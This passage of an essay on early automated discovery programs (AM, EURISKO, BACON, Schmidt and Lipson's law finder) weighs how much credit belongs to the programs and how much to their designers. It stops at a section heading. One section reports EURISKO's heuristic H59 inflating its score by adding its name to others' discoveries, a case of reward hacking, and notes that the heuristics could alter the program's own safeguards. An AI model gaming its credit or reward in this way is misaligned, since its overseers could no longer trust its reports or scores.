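The thesis depended on the heuristics, but Lenat never systematically removed them to test their effect. He decided to put this off until AM was much more developed. He expected the results to be hard to learn from, because removing some rules would bring back the specific problems he had added them to fix, and AM had never used others. If some rules were never used, the total of about 250 overstates how much knowledge AM drew on.

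He did suggest a good experiment, which was to stop AM just before a big discovery, remove the rule it was about to use, and see whether it made the discovery without it. If AM failed, the rule may have been essential, and if it succeeded, several rules may have contained the same knowledge. Repeating this for numbers, primes and unique factorisation would have produced far better evidence about the heuristics than any of the experiments he ran, although the interwoven code might have made it difficult to remove one rule without affecting others.

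EURISKO is a partial substitute. Lenat gave it the same starting concepts from set theory and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done, and it reproduced many of AM's results. So AM did not need such a long list. But Lenat condensed the rules with Herbert Simon and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe, and they all knew what AM had found when they started in 1978. Because experts had rewritten the rules, EURISKO's results can't show which of the original ones mattered.

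### Why the same changes failed on heuristics

A proper test of the Lisp explanation would keep the heuristics but apply them to a less suitable representation. Lenat unintentionally came close to running this test. From 1976 he tried to generate new heuristics by applying AM's existing ones to each other, just as AM had applied them to mathematical concepts, but "time after time, the results were terrible."

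The heuristics were written in pieces too large for AM's methods of combining and altering code, which suited pieces of about two lines. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and each part was a single block of Lisp, often more than a page long.

In the equality example, the two comparisons are joined by "and", their order doesn't matter, and each makes sense without the other, so deleting one leaves a meaningful test. In a longer program, "and" often means "do this, then that". If the first step makes a list and the second sorts it, deleting the first leaves nothing to sort. After many of its attempts to generalise code by deleting conditions had ended in errors, EURISKO produced a heuristic that distinguished these two uses of "and".

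To fix this, Lenat broke the heuristics into smaller parts. He noticed, for instance, that many rules printed something just before they finished, so he moved those commands into a separate slot for final printing. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and by his account the old methods then produced a high percentage of useful heuristics again.

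Short pieces did not guarantee good results. In one case EURISKO replaced "and" with "or" in the quick check for whether a heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed this check much more often, but it was actually relevant no more often than the original, and EURISKO deleted it.

This history is the strongest evidence for the Lisp explanation. Similar methods worked on short mathematical definitions, failed on long heuristics, and worked again once the heuristics were written in short pieces. But it is far from a controlled experiment, because much else about the program changed during the six years of work that included the redesign, and Lenat gave no success rates for heuristics before and after. He also derived general conditions for successful discovery from his experience with AM and EURISKO, then used them to explain the same two programs. He admitted that this was circular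 and that only new work could test the conditions.

AM's results depended on both its rules and the language it was written in. The heuristics strongly influenced where AM looked, and the random runs suggest that this mattered a great deal. Lisp and the starting concepts determined how likely a small change was to produce something worth finding. The experiments Lenat reported are not enough to measure how much each contributed.

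### Credit for a good representation

AM's defenders can reply that choosing a good representation is a legitimate part of science. Multiplication is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, but a person who uses Arabic numerals still does the calculation. Lenat took this view of his own field, and regarded inventing suitable new slots as one of EURISKO's most important long-term activities. Haase went further and described nearly all learning as forming new vocabulary from an existing one.

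This is a good defence of Lenat's research but a weaker one of AM, because people made most of the important choices. McCarthy designed Lisp, while Lenat chose bags, wrote CANONIZE and decided which slots a concept could have. AM could add concepts but could not change the set of slots. EURISKO could make modest changes to its own representation. For example, when its slot for the parts of a circuit became overcrowded, it created separate slots for gates, wires and other components.

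Lenat also saw a problem with using a mature field to study discovery. By the time people understand a subject well, they have developed a good notation for it, and that notation contains some of what they have learned. A program that starts with it will make discoveries more easily, which in his view gives "misleading information about the process of discovery". Starting with a good notation can be sensible engineering, but it can also weaken the evidence that the program would have succeeded in a field where nobody had developed one.

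One way to judge a representation is by whether it leads to ideas its designer did not have in mind. AM's did so at least once, when the program reached highly divisible numbers, a concept Lenat had never heard of and thought unpromising. But it soon stopped leading to such ideas.

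## Who won the tournaments, EURISKO or Lenat?

Lenat's remedy for AM's decline was to let a program revise its heuristics as well as its concepts. AM's heuristics were fixed code, but EURISKO stored both heuristics and concepts as units, its version of AM's forms with slots, so one heuristic could examine, score, copy, alter or delete another. Each unit had a Worth from 0 to 1,000. When several heuristics could help with a task, EURISKO preferred the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal. The heuristics included general methods such as generate-and-test, but Lenat found that few of these ever produced a useful result, so their Worths were low.

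EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, though by Lenat's account this always led to bugs. Russell Greiner, a Stanford colleague who helped build the language underlying the program, wrote in a March 1981 draft, *Overview of EURISKO*, that nearly everything in EURISKO was easy to modify, but that the user was still making almost all the significant changes. That July, Lenat won a war-game tournament with a fleet that he and EURISKO had designed.

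### The game

Trillion Credit Squadron was a contest based on Traveller, a science-fiction game from Game Designers' Workshop. Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships and used more than a hundred pages of rules to work out every ship's armour, engines, fuel, weapons and crew. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a Traveller forum thread started by collins355, includes the requirements for 1981. For example, a fleet could have at most 200 pilots, and some of its ships had to be able to collect fuel from a giant planet.

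Entrants then fought each other in pairs. They chose which ships to put in the front line and which to hold in reserve, picked targets and rolled dice. There was very little manoeuvring, so the result depended mostly on the fleet designs. The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, and had six knockout rounds. After each battle the winner's fleet returned to full strength.

Lenat had never played the game. He told the journalist George Johnson that he had "simply talked to people about it" and then had the program design a fleet. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) is the fullest early account by an outsider, though it relies heavily on Lenat's interviews and papers.

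### How EURISKO designed a fleet

Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game. Most described weapons, defences and kinds of damage. Three were new heuristics for managing simulated battles. They checked whether a battle was over, predicted the winner from the trend in each side's strength, and looked for endless loops. Lenat printed two of the 146 units in full, and their time stamps show that he created both on 4 June 1981, a month before the contest.

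He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one huge gun and some small weapons. EURISKO then repeated a cycle:

1. Change the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discard any fleet that broke the rules.
2. Simulate a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. Compare the winner with the loser, and write several general rules that would each have favoured the winning design.
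4. Check those rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, build new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and let them fight.
5. Use the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

The changes were random at first, but patterns soon appeared. More ships were better, and so were smaller ships and thicker armour. Dozens of simulations showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100. EURISKO also arrived at a broader rule, that the best choice was nearly always near, but not at, an extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed, and its main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

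Some features came from accidents. In one simulation, the only survivor of an otherwise awful fleet was a tiny, agile "lifeboat" that the enemy could not hit, round after round. EURISKO made a rule to include such a ship, then looked for a ship that could destroy one.

The starting fleet is good evidence in EURISKO's favour. It resembled what most entrants brought, and the fleet of about twenty giant ships that the game's designers had concluded was best, using their own mathematical model. The final fleet differed from the starting one in almost every respect, so Lenat had not supplied the answer at the start.

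### Ninety-six ships

A player who owned the tenth issue of the game's magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, reported that it printed the winning design. *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, reproduced a listing of the fleet. The purposes given here are partly Lenat's explanations and partly players' interpretations.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Apparent purpose |
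|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main battle line, with thick armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Refuelling the fleet |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | One large gun for killing armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | One easily aimed gun for killing lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Lifeboat |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unclear |

A typical opponent had about 20 large ships, most of which could sink only one ship per exchange of fire, and this achieved little against cheap ships. Usually, EURISKO's side lost about 15 ships in the first exchange and sank only 5. After the second exchange it led 70 ships to 11, and after the fourth, 46 to 1. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot.

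Several of the fleet's advantages were loopholes. One player on the mailing list explained that the defender chose which weapon of a given type a hit destroyed. Lenat confirmed that most of his ships carried a single, nearly useless laser just to absorb damage. Another loophole was that a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first such hit still left enough crew.

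The lifeboat decided the final. If Lenat began to lose, he could leave a lifeboat alone in the front line, withdraw everything else for repairs, and start the battle again, as often as he liked. He explained this to his opponent, who surrendered without fighting.

The main ships also needed detachable fuel tanks to travel the required distance. In the players' thread *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete argued that the fleet followed the rules as written, while another player thought the tanks should have disqualified it. Lenat did not record whether he or EURISKO had thought of using the tanks.

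The listing does not quite match the story. Lenat wrote of one purely defensive small ship, which became "unarmed" in Johnson's report, but the fleet had seven Wasps, each carrying missiles. Lenat described the lifeboat-killer as having no armour, yet the Queller's design code includes some. No class is listed with a crew of 101, although the 131 people on each main ship would also have dropped to 100. The printed prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over budget unless the rules gave a discount for building in quantity. These discrepancies suggest that Lenat's descriptions of the fleet were loose, but they don't cast doubt on the win.

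### What other records confirm

The magazine is the best independent evidence that Lenat won in 1981 and of the fleet he used. According to the player who had the issue, it called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer, so it can't confirm EURISKO's part in the design.

Lenat wrote that the victory made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists three national contests in the year of that victory, each with a different winner, and no play-off between the winners. The blogger thought Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winners, whose fleets were conventional.

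There is less evidence for 1982. According to Lenat, the organisers banned repairs during battle, so EURISKO designed a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again. *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for a listing of that fleet. The claim that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand comes from Lenat's interview with Johnson. A participant in doomhunk's thread, *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, remembered the contest's requirements changing every year, on a schedule published well in advance. Both accounts could be right if the organisers also made unscheduled changes to close the loopholes.

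The second win could be stronger evidence than the first that EURISKO had learned. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough to find a winning design in 1981, but that by the second tournament EURISKO had general heuristics that still applied under the new rules. However, Lenat also had a year to learn about the game, and nobody separated what he had learned from what the program had learned.

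Lenat told Johnson that he stayed away in 1983 because the organisers had threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won. In a paper he had revised in October 1982, he was still looking forward to the next contest. *Eurisko and TCS*, another page of the players' thread, has second-hand remarks from two of the game's publishers, Marc Miller and Loren Wiseman, that neither confirm nor deny the threat. When someone asked Wiseman why the company had never consulted Lenat about fixing the rules, he replied that they hadn't thought to ask.

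*Review of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, May 1983) is a three-page assessment held at Stanford, with Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors. It is filed with reviews of the Heuristic Programming Project, Lenat's research group, so it was not an outside audit.

### What could 60/40 mean?

By 1982, EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on fleet design. Lenat went through the results about every 12 machine hours, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". If he kept to that schedule, he intervened about a hundred times. Lenat split the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone.

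Lenat therefore did part of the evaluation. EURISKO tested its fleets in simulated battles, but Lenat judged the rules that determined which fleets it would try next.

Lenat's description of who did what gives the program more credit than his percentages do. He wrote that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He said he recognised the importance of the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time before EURISKO corrected them. On this account, EURISKO would eventually have reached the same results by itself, though perhaps not by the July deadline.

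It isn't obvious what the 60 and the 40 measure. One standard method from game theory, the Shapley value, considers each order in which the contributors could have joined and averages what each of them adds. Let *L* be Lenat's chance of winning alone, *E* be EURISKO's, and *B* be their chance together. Then:

Lenat's credit = ½ × [*L* + (*B* − *E*)]

EURISKO's credit = ½ × [*E* + (*B* − *L*)]

If neither could have won alone, *L* and *E* are both zero and the credit splits evenly, whatever *B* is. If they were certain to win together, a 60/40 split requires Lenat's chance of winning alone to be 20 percentage points higher than EURISKO's. Lenat may have been measuring something else, such as effort or the number of good ideas, but he gave no calculation.

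EURISKO's records could have helped separate its contribution from Lenat's. Each unit had a slot called MyCreator, which named the person or heuristic that had made it, and another for the time of its creation. Lenat could have used these slots to count how many of the final design rules came from EURISKO. With a log of his morning edits, he could also have reported how many rules he deleted and whether he had rewarded the ones that produced the winning fleet, but he published none of these figures.

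A better test would have compared several ways of designing a fleet:

- **Lenat alone:** a month with the rulebooks and the battle simulator, but no heuristics.
- **EURISKO alone:** the same run without the morning edits.
- **Plain evolutionary search:** the same starting fleet, random changes, simulator and computing time, keeping whichever fleet won but drawing no rules from the battles.

Each method would need several runs, and the resulting fleets would have to fight the same set of opponents.

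Plain evolutionary search is the most important comparison, because it might have done well. It builds on its earlier winners, and much of EURISKO's progress came from gradual trends towards smaller, more numerous and better armoured ships. Lenat's argument was that the search space was too big for systematic or random methods, which don't build on earlier results in this way. With 50 settings per ship and about ten values for each, there are around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Players in *Eurisko and TCS* disagreed about how much evolutionary search could do. One thought it might produce the main ship but "hardly the entire fleet", because the specialist ships only help if the simulator also uses them well. Another thought it could handle both the designs and the line of battle. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on a discussion site, proposed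 testing this by trying to repeat the win with ordinary methods.

Lenat came closest to this comparison in a simulation of competing animals. He reported almost no progress when mutations were random and rapid progress when heuristics guided them. One offspring, for instance, had thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears all at once. The result supports his view that heuristics helped, but his 1983 paper gave no figures, and coordinated changes may matter more in breeding animals than in designing fleets.

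Like EURISKO's fleet, the runner-up's had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but it was less extreme and had no lifeboats. Lenat did not say how the runner-up had designed it. If the runner-up designed it by hand, a person could find the central idea without EURISKO, and the program's distinctive contribution was to push that idea further and add the specialist ships.

### The heuristic that took credit

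EURISKO's records of who had discovered what were not entirely reliable either. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why. After close monitoring, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson's version, which also comes from Lenat, describes a heuristic that "in effect, had learned how to cheat" by looking for highly rated concepts and putting its name in their MyCreator slots.

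EURISKO generated many heuristics and favoured those with high scores. H59 scored highly because of a flaw in how the program gave credit, which researchers now call reward hacking. This did not require any notion of cheating. H59 discovered nothing, and its score only led EURISKO to favour it. The loopholes in the fleet design came from a similar process, but they also worked in San Mateo because the tournament and the simulator used the same rules.

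Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

Another problem went away without intervention. During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and that heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

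## Did BACON rediscover Kepler's third law?

With EURISKO, it is hard to separate the program's work from Lenat's edits. BACON was much simpler. Before it started, people gave it two columns of numbers and a limit on how far the results could deviate from a perfect pattern, and the debate about BACON is mostly about those inputs.

Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619. It relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to its period, *P*, the time it takes to complete an orbit. The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is the same for every planet. Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow used the law as an example in *Scientific Discovery*, their 1987 book about BACON.

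### Three rules and six numbers

The simplest version of the program applied these rules over and over:

- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, consider their product.
- If a quantity is constant, propose a law.

It also proposed a law if one quantity plotted against another gave a straight line. The book's example has three planets:

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
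|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) rise together, so BACON tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That term rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet.

The planets in BACON's data were imaginary. The BACON team wrote that the data "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly", in a passage quoted in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critique by Heeffer, a historian of science at Ghent University. But BACON's rules also work on real planets. In *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, Schaffer (1993) applied them to modern figures for Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter. With distances in millions of miles and periods in days, *D*³/*P*²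 was between 6.024 and 6.035 for all five.

Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt BACON and found that in a run just long enough to reach Kepler's law, the program had only ten possible relations to search. As with AM and Lisp, the permitted steps suited the target, because multiplying and dividing two quantities soon produces laws made of simple powers, such as Kepler's.

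Heeffer objects that infinitely many other laws fit the three imaginary planets. One of them is

*P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10

which also gives periods of 1, 8 and 27. He calls this formula simpler than Kepler's law and concludes that the team had set up BACON's rules to find the answer they wanted. The comparison is a little unfair, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can always fit three planets, while Kepler's law has only one. A fourth planet would have exposed the difference. If distances are in multiples of the Earth's and periods are in years, Mercury's distance is 0.387, and Heeffer's formula gives it a period of about minus nine days. Still, he is right that three points can't single out a law. BACON settled on Kepler's because its rules built only certain kinds of formula.

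### Who chose the columns?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued more broadly in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* that much of AI, including BACON, started from hand-coded representations and so skipped the work of making sense of a complicated situation. Before BACON looked for Kepler's third law, somebody had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare. An astronomer who had recorded ten quantities for each planet would have had 45 pairs to choose from, and more chances of finding a meaningless pattern.

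A later version, BACON.3, used data on real planets. Heeffer compared its distances with those available to Kepler and found them practically the same. But the program was given the angle at different times between each planet and a fixed star, as seen from the Sun, rather than the planet's period. It calculated how fast this angle changed and used that rate to find the law. Heeffer points out that no table of such angles appears in the book where Kepler published the law.

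This objection is weaker than it looks, because the rate is just 360 degrees divided by the period. The Earth's period is about 365.25 days, which gives the 0.986 degrees a day that BACON.3 used. A bigger problem is that the angles are given as seen from the Sun. Nobody has measured them from there, and calculating them from observations made on Earth requires a model of the solar system. BACON.3 therefore started with data that depended on Copernicus's work.

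Heeffer has a stronger case on the sine law of refraction, another of BACON's rediscoveries. When light bends as it passes from one material into another, the sines of the angles before and after have a constant ratio for that pair of materials. The team acknowledged in a note that they gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles. In Heeffer's reproduction of the table, three of the sines are greater than 1, which is impossible, so someone must have calculated them from the law.

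Ptolemy's second-century tables were the main authority on refraction for centuries. Heeffer found that a different law fits them perfectly. For light passing from air into water, with the angle of incidence *i* in tens of degrees, the angle of refraction in degrees is (33*i* − *i*²)/4. This gives 8 degrees for an angle of 10 and 50 degrees for an angle of 80, as in Ptolemy's table. The formula fits because someone had smoothed the measurements so that each increase was half a degree smaller than the one before. A program looking for an exact pattern in this table would have discovered the smoothing. Kepler noticed the same regularity in a medieval version of the table and concluded that its author had adjusted the figures.

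Heeffer also argues that Kepler did not find the third law by BACON's method. Kepler believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry and musical harmony, and he often started with a proportion and checked it against observations. By his own account, he thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a faulty calculation, and returned to it on 15 May, after seventeen years of work on the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Heeffer concedes that Kepler did not explain where the idea came from, but still concludes that BACON's method does not fit the discovery at all, which is more than the evidence can support.

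Kepler's notes on refraction are more detailed. He drew a diagram of light entering water, tried eleven ratios of lengths in it, and rejected each one, usually because it changed with the angle of the light. He never tried the right ratio, although his diagram contained it. He chose ratios from geometry instead of trends in a table, but testing one after another to see whether it stays constant is similar to what BACON did.

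### The team's defence, and fourteen students

The BACON team guessed in their book that finding patterns in numbers took up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Langley and Nordhausen (1986), in *A Framework for Empirical Discovery*, distinguished between laws, such as Kepler's third, which summarise data, and theories, which explain them. By their account, most of BACON's work was defining new quantities, such as *D*³/*P*², that made a law easy to state.

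This defence works if choosing the quantities and finding the pattern are separate tasks. Chalmers and colleagues argued that the two can't be separated even in principle, and that imagining another module to supply the right representation would not rescue BACON. The narrower claim that people chose the two columns and BACON found a formula relating them is enough for judging credit.

The team also suggested that scientists sometimes got a law wrong at first because they accepted too loose a fit. BACON could imitate this if someone gave it a generous tolerance and then tightened it. In Schaffer's figures for the planets, *D*/*P* stays within about 60 percent of its average, so with a tolerance of 60 percent BACON could have stopped there and proposed that period is proportional to distance. Since the tolerance can be set to produce either answer, it doesn't explain why Kepler needed so many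 years to reach the right one.

Simon looked for further evidence by studying people. For *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave fourteen students the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented, and recorded the students' attempts to find a law. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The students' search methods resembled BACON's heuristics.

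The experiment is good evidence that people can find the law this way without exceptional talent and without knowing that astronomy is involved, but it can't show that Kepler did. It also doesn't answer the objection about supplied variables, because the students, like BACON, received the two relevant columns and knew they were looking for a relation between them. If anything, it suggests that finding the relation was fairly easy once somebody had done the rest of the work.

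### Schaffer's hundred cases

BACON's users also had to choose a tolerance, because real measurements never fit a law exactly. The program treated a quantity as constant if every value lay within a set percentage of the average. To find Ohm's law in Ohm's own measurements, for example, it needed a tolerance of at least 14.1 percent. Schaffer, a computer scientist, reported that the BACON team had used a different tolerance for each of the three real data sets in its demonstrations (7.5, 15 and 30 percent). Each tolerance was just high enough for the program to produce the historical law.

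A person who doesn't know the answer can't choose the tolerance this way, and too loose a tolerance can make BACON accept a false pattern. At 30 percent, even the imaginary planets pass its test for a straight line. The period rises by 7/3 per unit of distance between planets A and B, and by 19/5 between B and C, and both figures are within 24 percent of their average.

Schaffer wanted to know how BACON would do on problems that nobody had picked to suit it. He went through issues of the *Physical Review* from the first two decades of the twentieth century and collected every case in which a scientist had printed a table of data and proposed a relation between two quantities. He developed his methods on earlier cases, then froze all the programs and settings before gathering 100 new cases. A program's answer counted as a match if it had the same form as the scientist's relation, even if the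 constants differed.

| Method | Matched the scientist | Gave a different answer | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON's rules, 30% tolerance | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| BACON's rules, 15% tolerance | 25 | 24 | 51 |
| BACON's rules, 7.5% tolerance | 18 | 14 | 68 |
| BACON limited to simple relations, 10% tolerance | 19 | 12 | 69 |
| Schaffer's own method, E* | 32 | 10 | 58 |

The numbers are rounded because some cases contained several data sets and could score a fraction. In the first three rows, Schaffer gave BACON the benefit of the doubt when more than one relation passed its test.

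BACON could find scientists' laws in data it had never seen, without knowing any physics. But at 30 percent tolerance it produced almost one false lead for every match, and lowering the tolerance reduced the matches nearly as fast as the false leads. Its more elaborate formulas were particularly unreliable. At 15 percent tolerance, they matched the scientist's law in fewer than one case and differed from it in more than nine.

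Schaffer then ran the kind of ablation that Lenat never ran on AM's heuristics. He replaced BACON's search with a list of six simple formulas and kept only the test for constancy. On the last 75 cases, this version matched the scientist 13 times, while the limited version of BACON matched about 10 times, with a similar proportion of false leads. The rules about rising and falling quantities, which had made BACON look like a discoverer, contributed little or nothing on these problems.

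The difficult part was deciding when to accept a formula. E* used only the same six relations and a straight line, but it tested them more strictly. It checked whether the best formula fitted much better than its nearest rivals and, for straight lines, whether the remaining errors formed a pattern. This cut false leads to about one for every three matches. E* still succeeded in only about a third of cases, and every case involved just two quantities that a scientist had already selected for publication.

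Schaffer's standard was imperfect because an answer that differed from the scientist's might have been a real pattern the scientist missed. He thought this unlikely, since scientists knew so much more about their subject. From his *Physical Review* cases, Schaffer also found that the journal very rarely contained data from experiments that varied two quantities and held everything else fixed. Programs such as BACON.3 needed such data for problems with many quantities, so his finding cast doubt on the common assumption that it would be available.

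### A pendulum and a score

Later programs took on harder problems. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) recounts that one of them, LAGRANGE, looked for differential equations, which describe how things change over time. The most famous successor was Schmidt and Lipson's program at Cornell University. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), they wrote that it had found laws of physics "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

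Schmidt and Lipson used motion tracking to record weights sliding between springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first and can move chaotically. Their program started with random equations made of variables, constants, arithmetic, sines and cosines. It kept the equations that scored well, then altered and recombined them. The program found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian, a formula for its total energy, in 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, or in 7 to 8 hours if it started with pieces of the equations it had found for simpler devices.

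Schmidt and Lipson's main innovation was their score, which measured whether a formula could predict how one variable changes relative to another. Looking for any formula that stays constant is useless, because sin²*x* + cos²*x* is always 1, however a pendulum moves.

Take a weight on a spring, in units where its acceleration is always −*x*. When its position *x* is 3 and its velocity *v* is 4, the position is increasing at a rate of 4 and the velocity is changing at a rate of −3. The data therefore give 4/(−3), or −4/3, as the change in *x* for each unit of change in *v*. Now take *x*² + *v*², which is proportional to the energy. At this point it increases by 6 for each small unit of *x* and by 8 for each small unit of *v*. For the total to stay the same, the two effects must cancel:

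6 × (change in *x*) + 8 × (change in *v*) = 0

This also gives −8/6, or −4/3, so the formula passes. Sin²*x* + cos²*x* doesn't respond to either variable, so it predicts nothing.

In the example, the two rates for *x*² + *v*² give 8/6, and a minus sign turns that into the right answer, −4/3. Schmidt and Lipson noted that the sign was adjustable. Without the minus sign, *x*² + *v*² fails and *v*² − *x*² passes, because 8/(−6) is −4/3. The formula *v*² − *x*² is proportional to the weight's Lagrangian, its energy of motion minus its stored energy, which physicists use to derive equations of motion. Whoever sets the sign therefore chooses between two kinds of law.

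The researchers were open about other choices they made, such as which variables to give the program. With positions alone, it found that a pendulum moves in a circle. With velocities added, it found energy laws, and with accelerations, equations of motion. Each search produced a list of about ten equations, which the researchers inspected before picking one. In their experiments, the equation at the point where accuracy suddenly jumped was always an exact law, which suggests that they could have used a fixed rule to choose.

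### Was the physics in the score?

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the score and made two objections. The first was that, for systems with more than two variables, the published version gave every formula the same mark. This version allowed for the variables depending on one another. Suppose *x* changes *r* times as fast as *y* in the data, and a formula changes by *a* for each unit of *x* and *b* for each unit of *y*. The score compares *r* with

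(*b* + *ra*) ÷ (*a* + *b*/*r*)

The numerator is always *r* times the denominator, so the fraction always equals *r*. If *r* is 2, for example, then *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 give 11/5.5 = 2, and *a* = 1 and *b* = 7 give 9/4.5 = 2. Schmidt and Lipson had worked through this calculation for the double pendulum to show that the energy formula passed, but any other formula would have passed too.

Hillar and Sommer's algebra is correct, but it assumes that *x* and *y* are the two variables that depend on each other. The supporting material for the 2009 paper also allows *x* to depend on a third variable, and scores each formula by its worst result across the possible choices. The terms then no longer cancel, and the score can distinguish between formulas. The published description was at best unclear, and its only worked example was a case where the score could not distinguish between them.

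Their second objection concerns the claim about prior knowledge. They thought the program had probably used a simpler score, close to the one in the spring example, and asked what it would mean if *x* was a position and *y* its velocity. For a single weight on a spring, the condition requires only that the formula stay constant, which is ordinary calculus. For two weights joined by a spring, it also requires the effects of one weight's position and velocity to cancel by themselves, whatever the other weight does. Total energy meets this condition because each weight obeys Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). Total momentum also stays constant if no outside force acts on the weights, but it fails the condition.

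Hillar and Sommer showed that the condition, with the opposite sign, amounts to Newton's second law for systems with a simple kinetic energy formula. The double pendulum's formula is more complicated, which they suggested was why Schmidt and Lipson had found its Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian. They concluded that the claim of "no prior knowledge" appeared to be false. This part of their case depends on a guess about what the program did, so checking the code could confirm or refute it.

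*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment. An earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2009), had already prompted a rebuttal from Schmidt that year. Despite the criticism, *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2010) repeated that the system had found the laws without any prior knowledge of physics.

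The claim that the program worked "without any prior knowledge" is too strong, even if Hillar and Sommer guessed wrong about the code. The program contained no list of physical laws, and it did find the equations in noisy measurements. But its developers designed the score to reward conserved quantities, which they knew to be important in physics, and they chose variables that steered it towards particular laws. When they removed sine and cosine from its building blocks, it could only approximate the pendulum's energy.

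Lipson has described a more ambitious aim for Eureqa, the program that came out of this work. In Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, he says users should give it every variable they have, even the number of dentists per square mile, and let it find the few that matter. Success at this would largely meet the objection from Chalmers and colleagues, but the pendulum experiments did not test that ability.

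### Law-finding in 2025 and 2026

Programs can now recover known formulas very reliably from clean data. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) describes a test on 100 laws from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, in which Eureqa recovered 71 and a newer program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100. Each law came with 100,000 observations and no measurement error, so the test was far easier in that respect than Schaffer's. AI Hilbert differs in how it uses prior knowledge. Its users write what they already believe about a problem as equations, and it searches for a law that follows from them and agrees with the data. Readers can therefore see at least some of the human input.

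Miller and Banerjee compared their rebuilt version of BACON with PySR, a modern program that evolves equations. On noisy versions of the ideal gas law and Ohm's law, with only 27 data points, BACON came closer to the true values. PySR did better on larger and more complicated problems. However, they counted BACON as successful if any combination of its settings found the law, a practice Schaffer had criticised in 1993. In another test, they gave BACON the form of the answer and left it to find only the coefficients, while PySR had to find both. BACON's error was smaller by a factor of several thousand, but because of that advantage, the result is weak evidence of which program is better at discovering laws.

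Researchers now use language models to search for equations too. In LLM-SR, a method from 2024, a model writes candidate equations as short programs. By October 2026, researchers were using AI agents to look for new formulas as well as known ones, and *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) covers both a rediscovery and new results on the amplitudes of water waves. Such a system has prior knowledge of physics, because its model was trained on text that includes physics textbooks. If it produces Kepler's third law from a table of distances and periods, it may have recognised the planets and recalled the law.

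## Which early programs gave scientists results they could use?

BACON's users could adjust its settings until it found the laws they already knew, but a chemist with an unidentified compound can't do that. A few early programs and methods worked on problems nobody had solved yet, and chemists, mathematicians and biologists published the results. People also contributed a great deal to these successes, but it is usually easier to tell what they contributed than it is with BACON.

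### DENDRAL and its chemists

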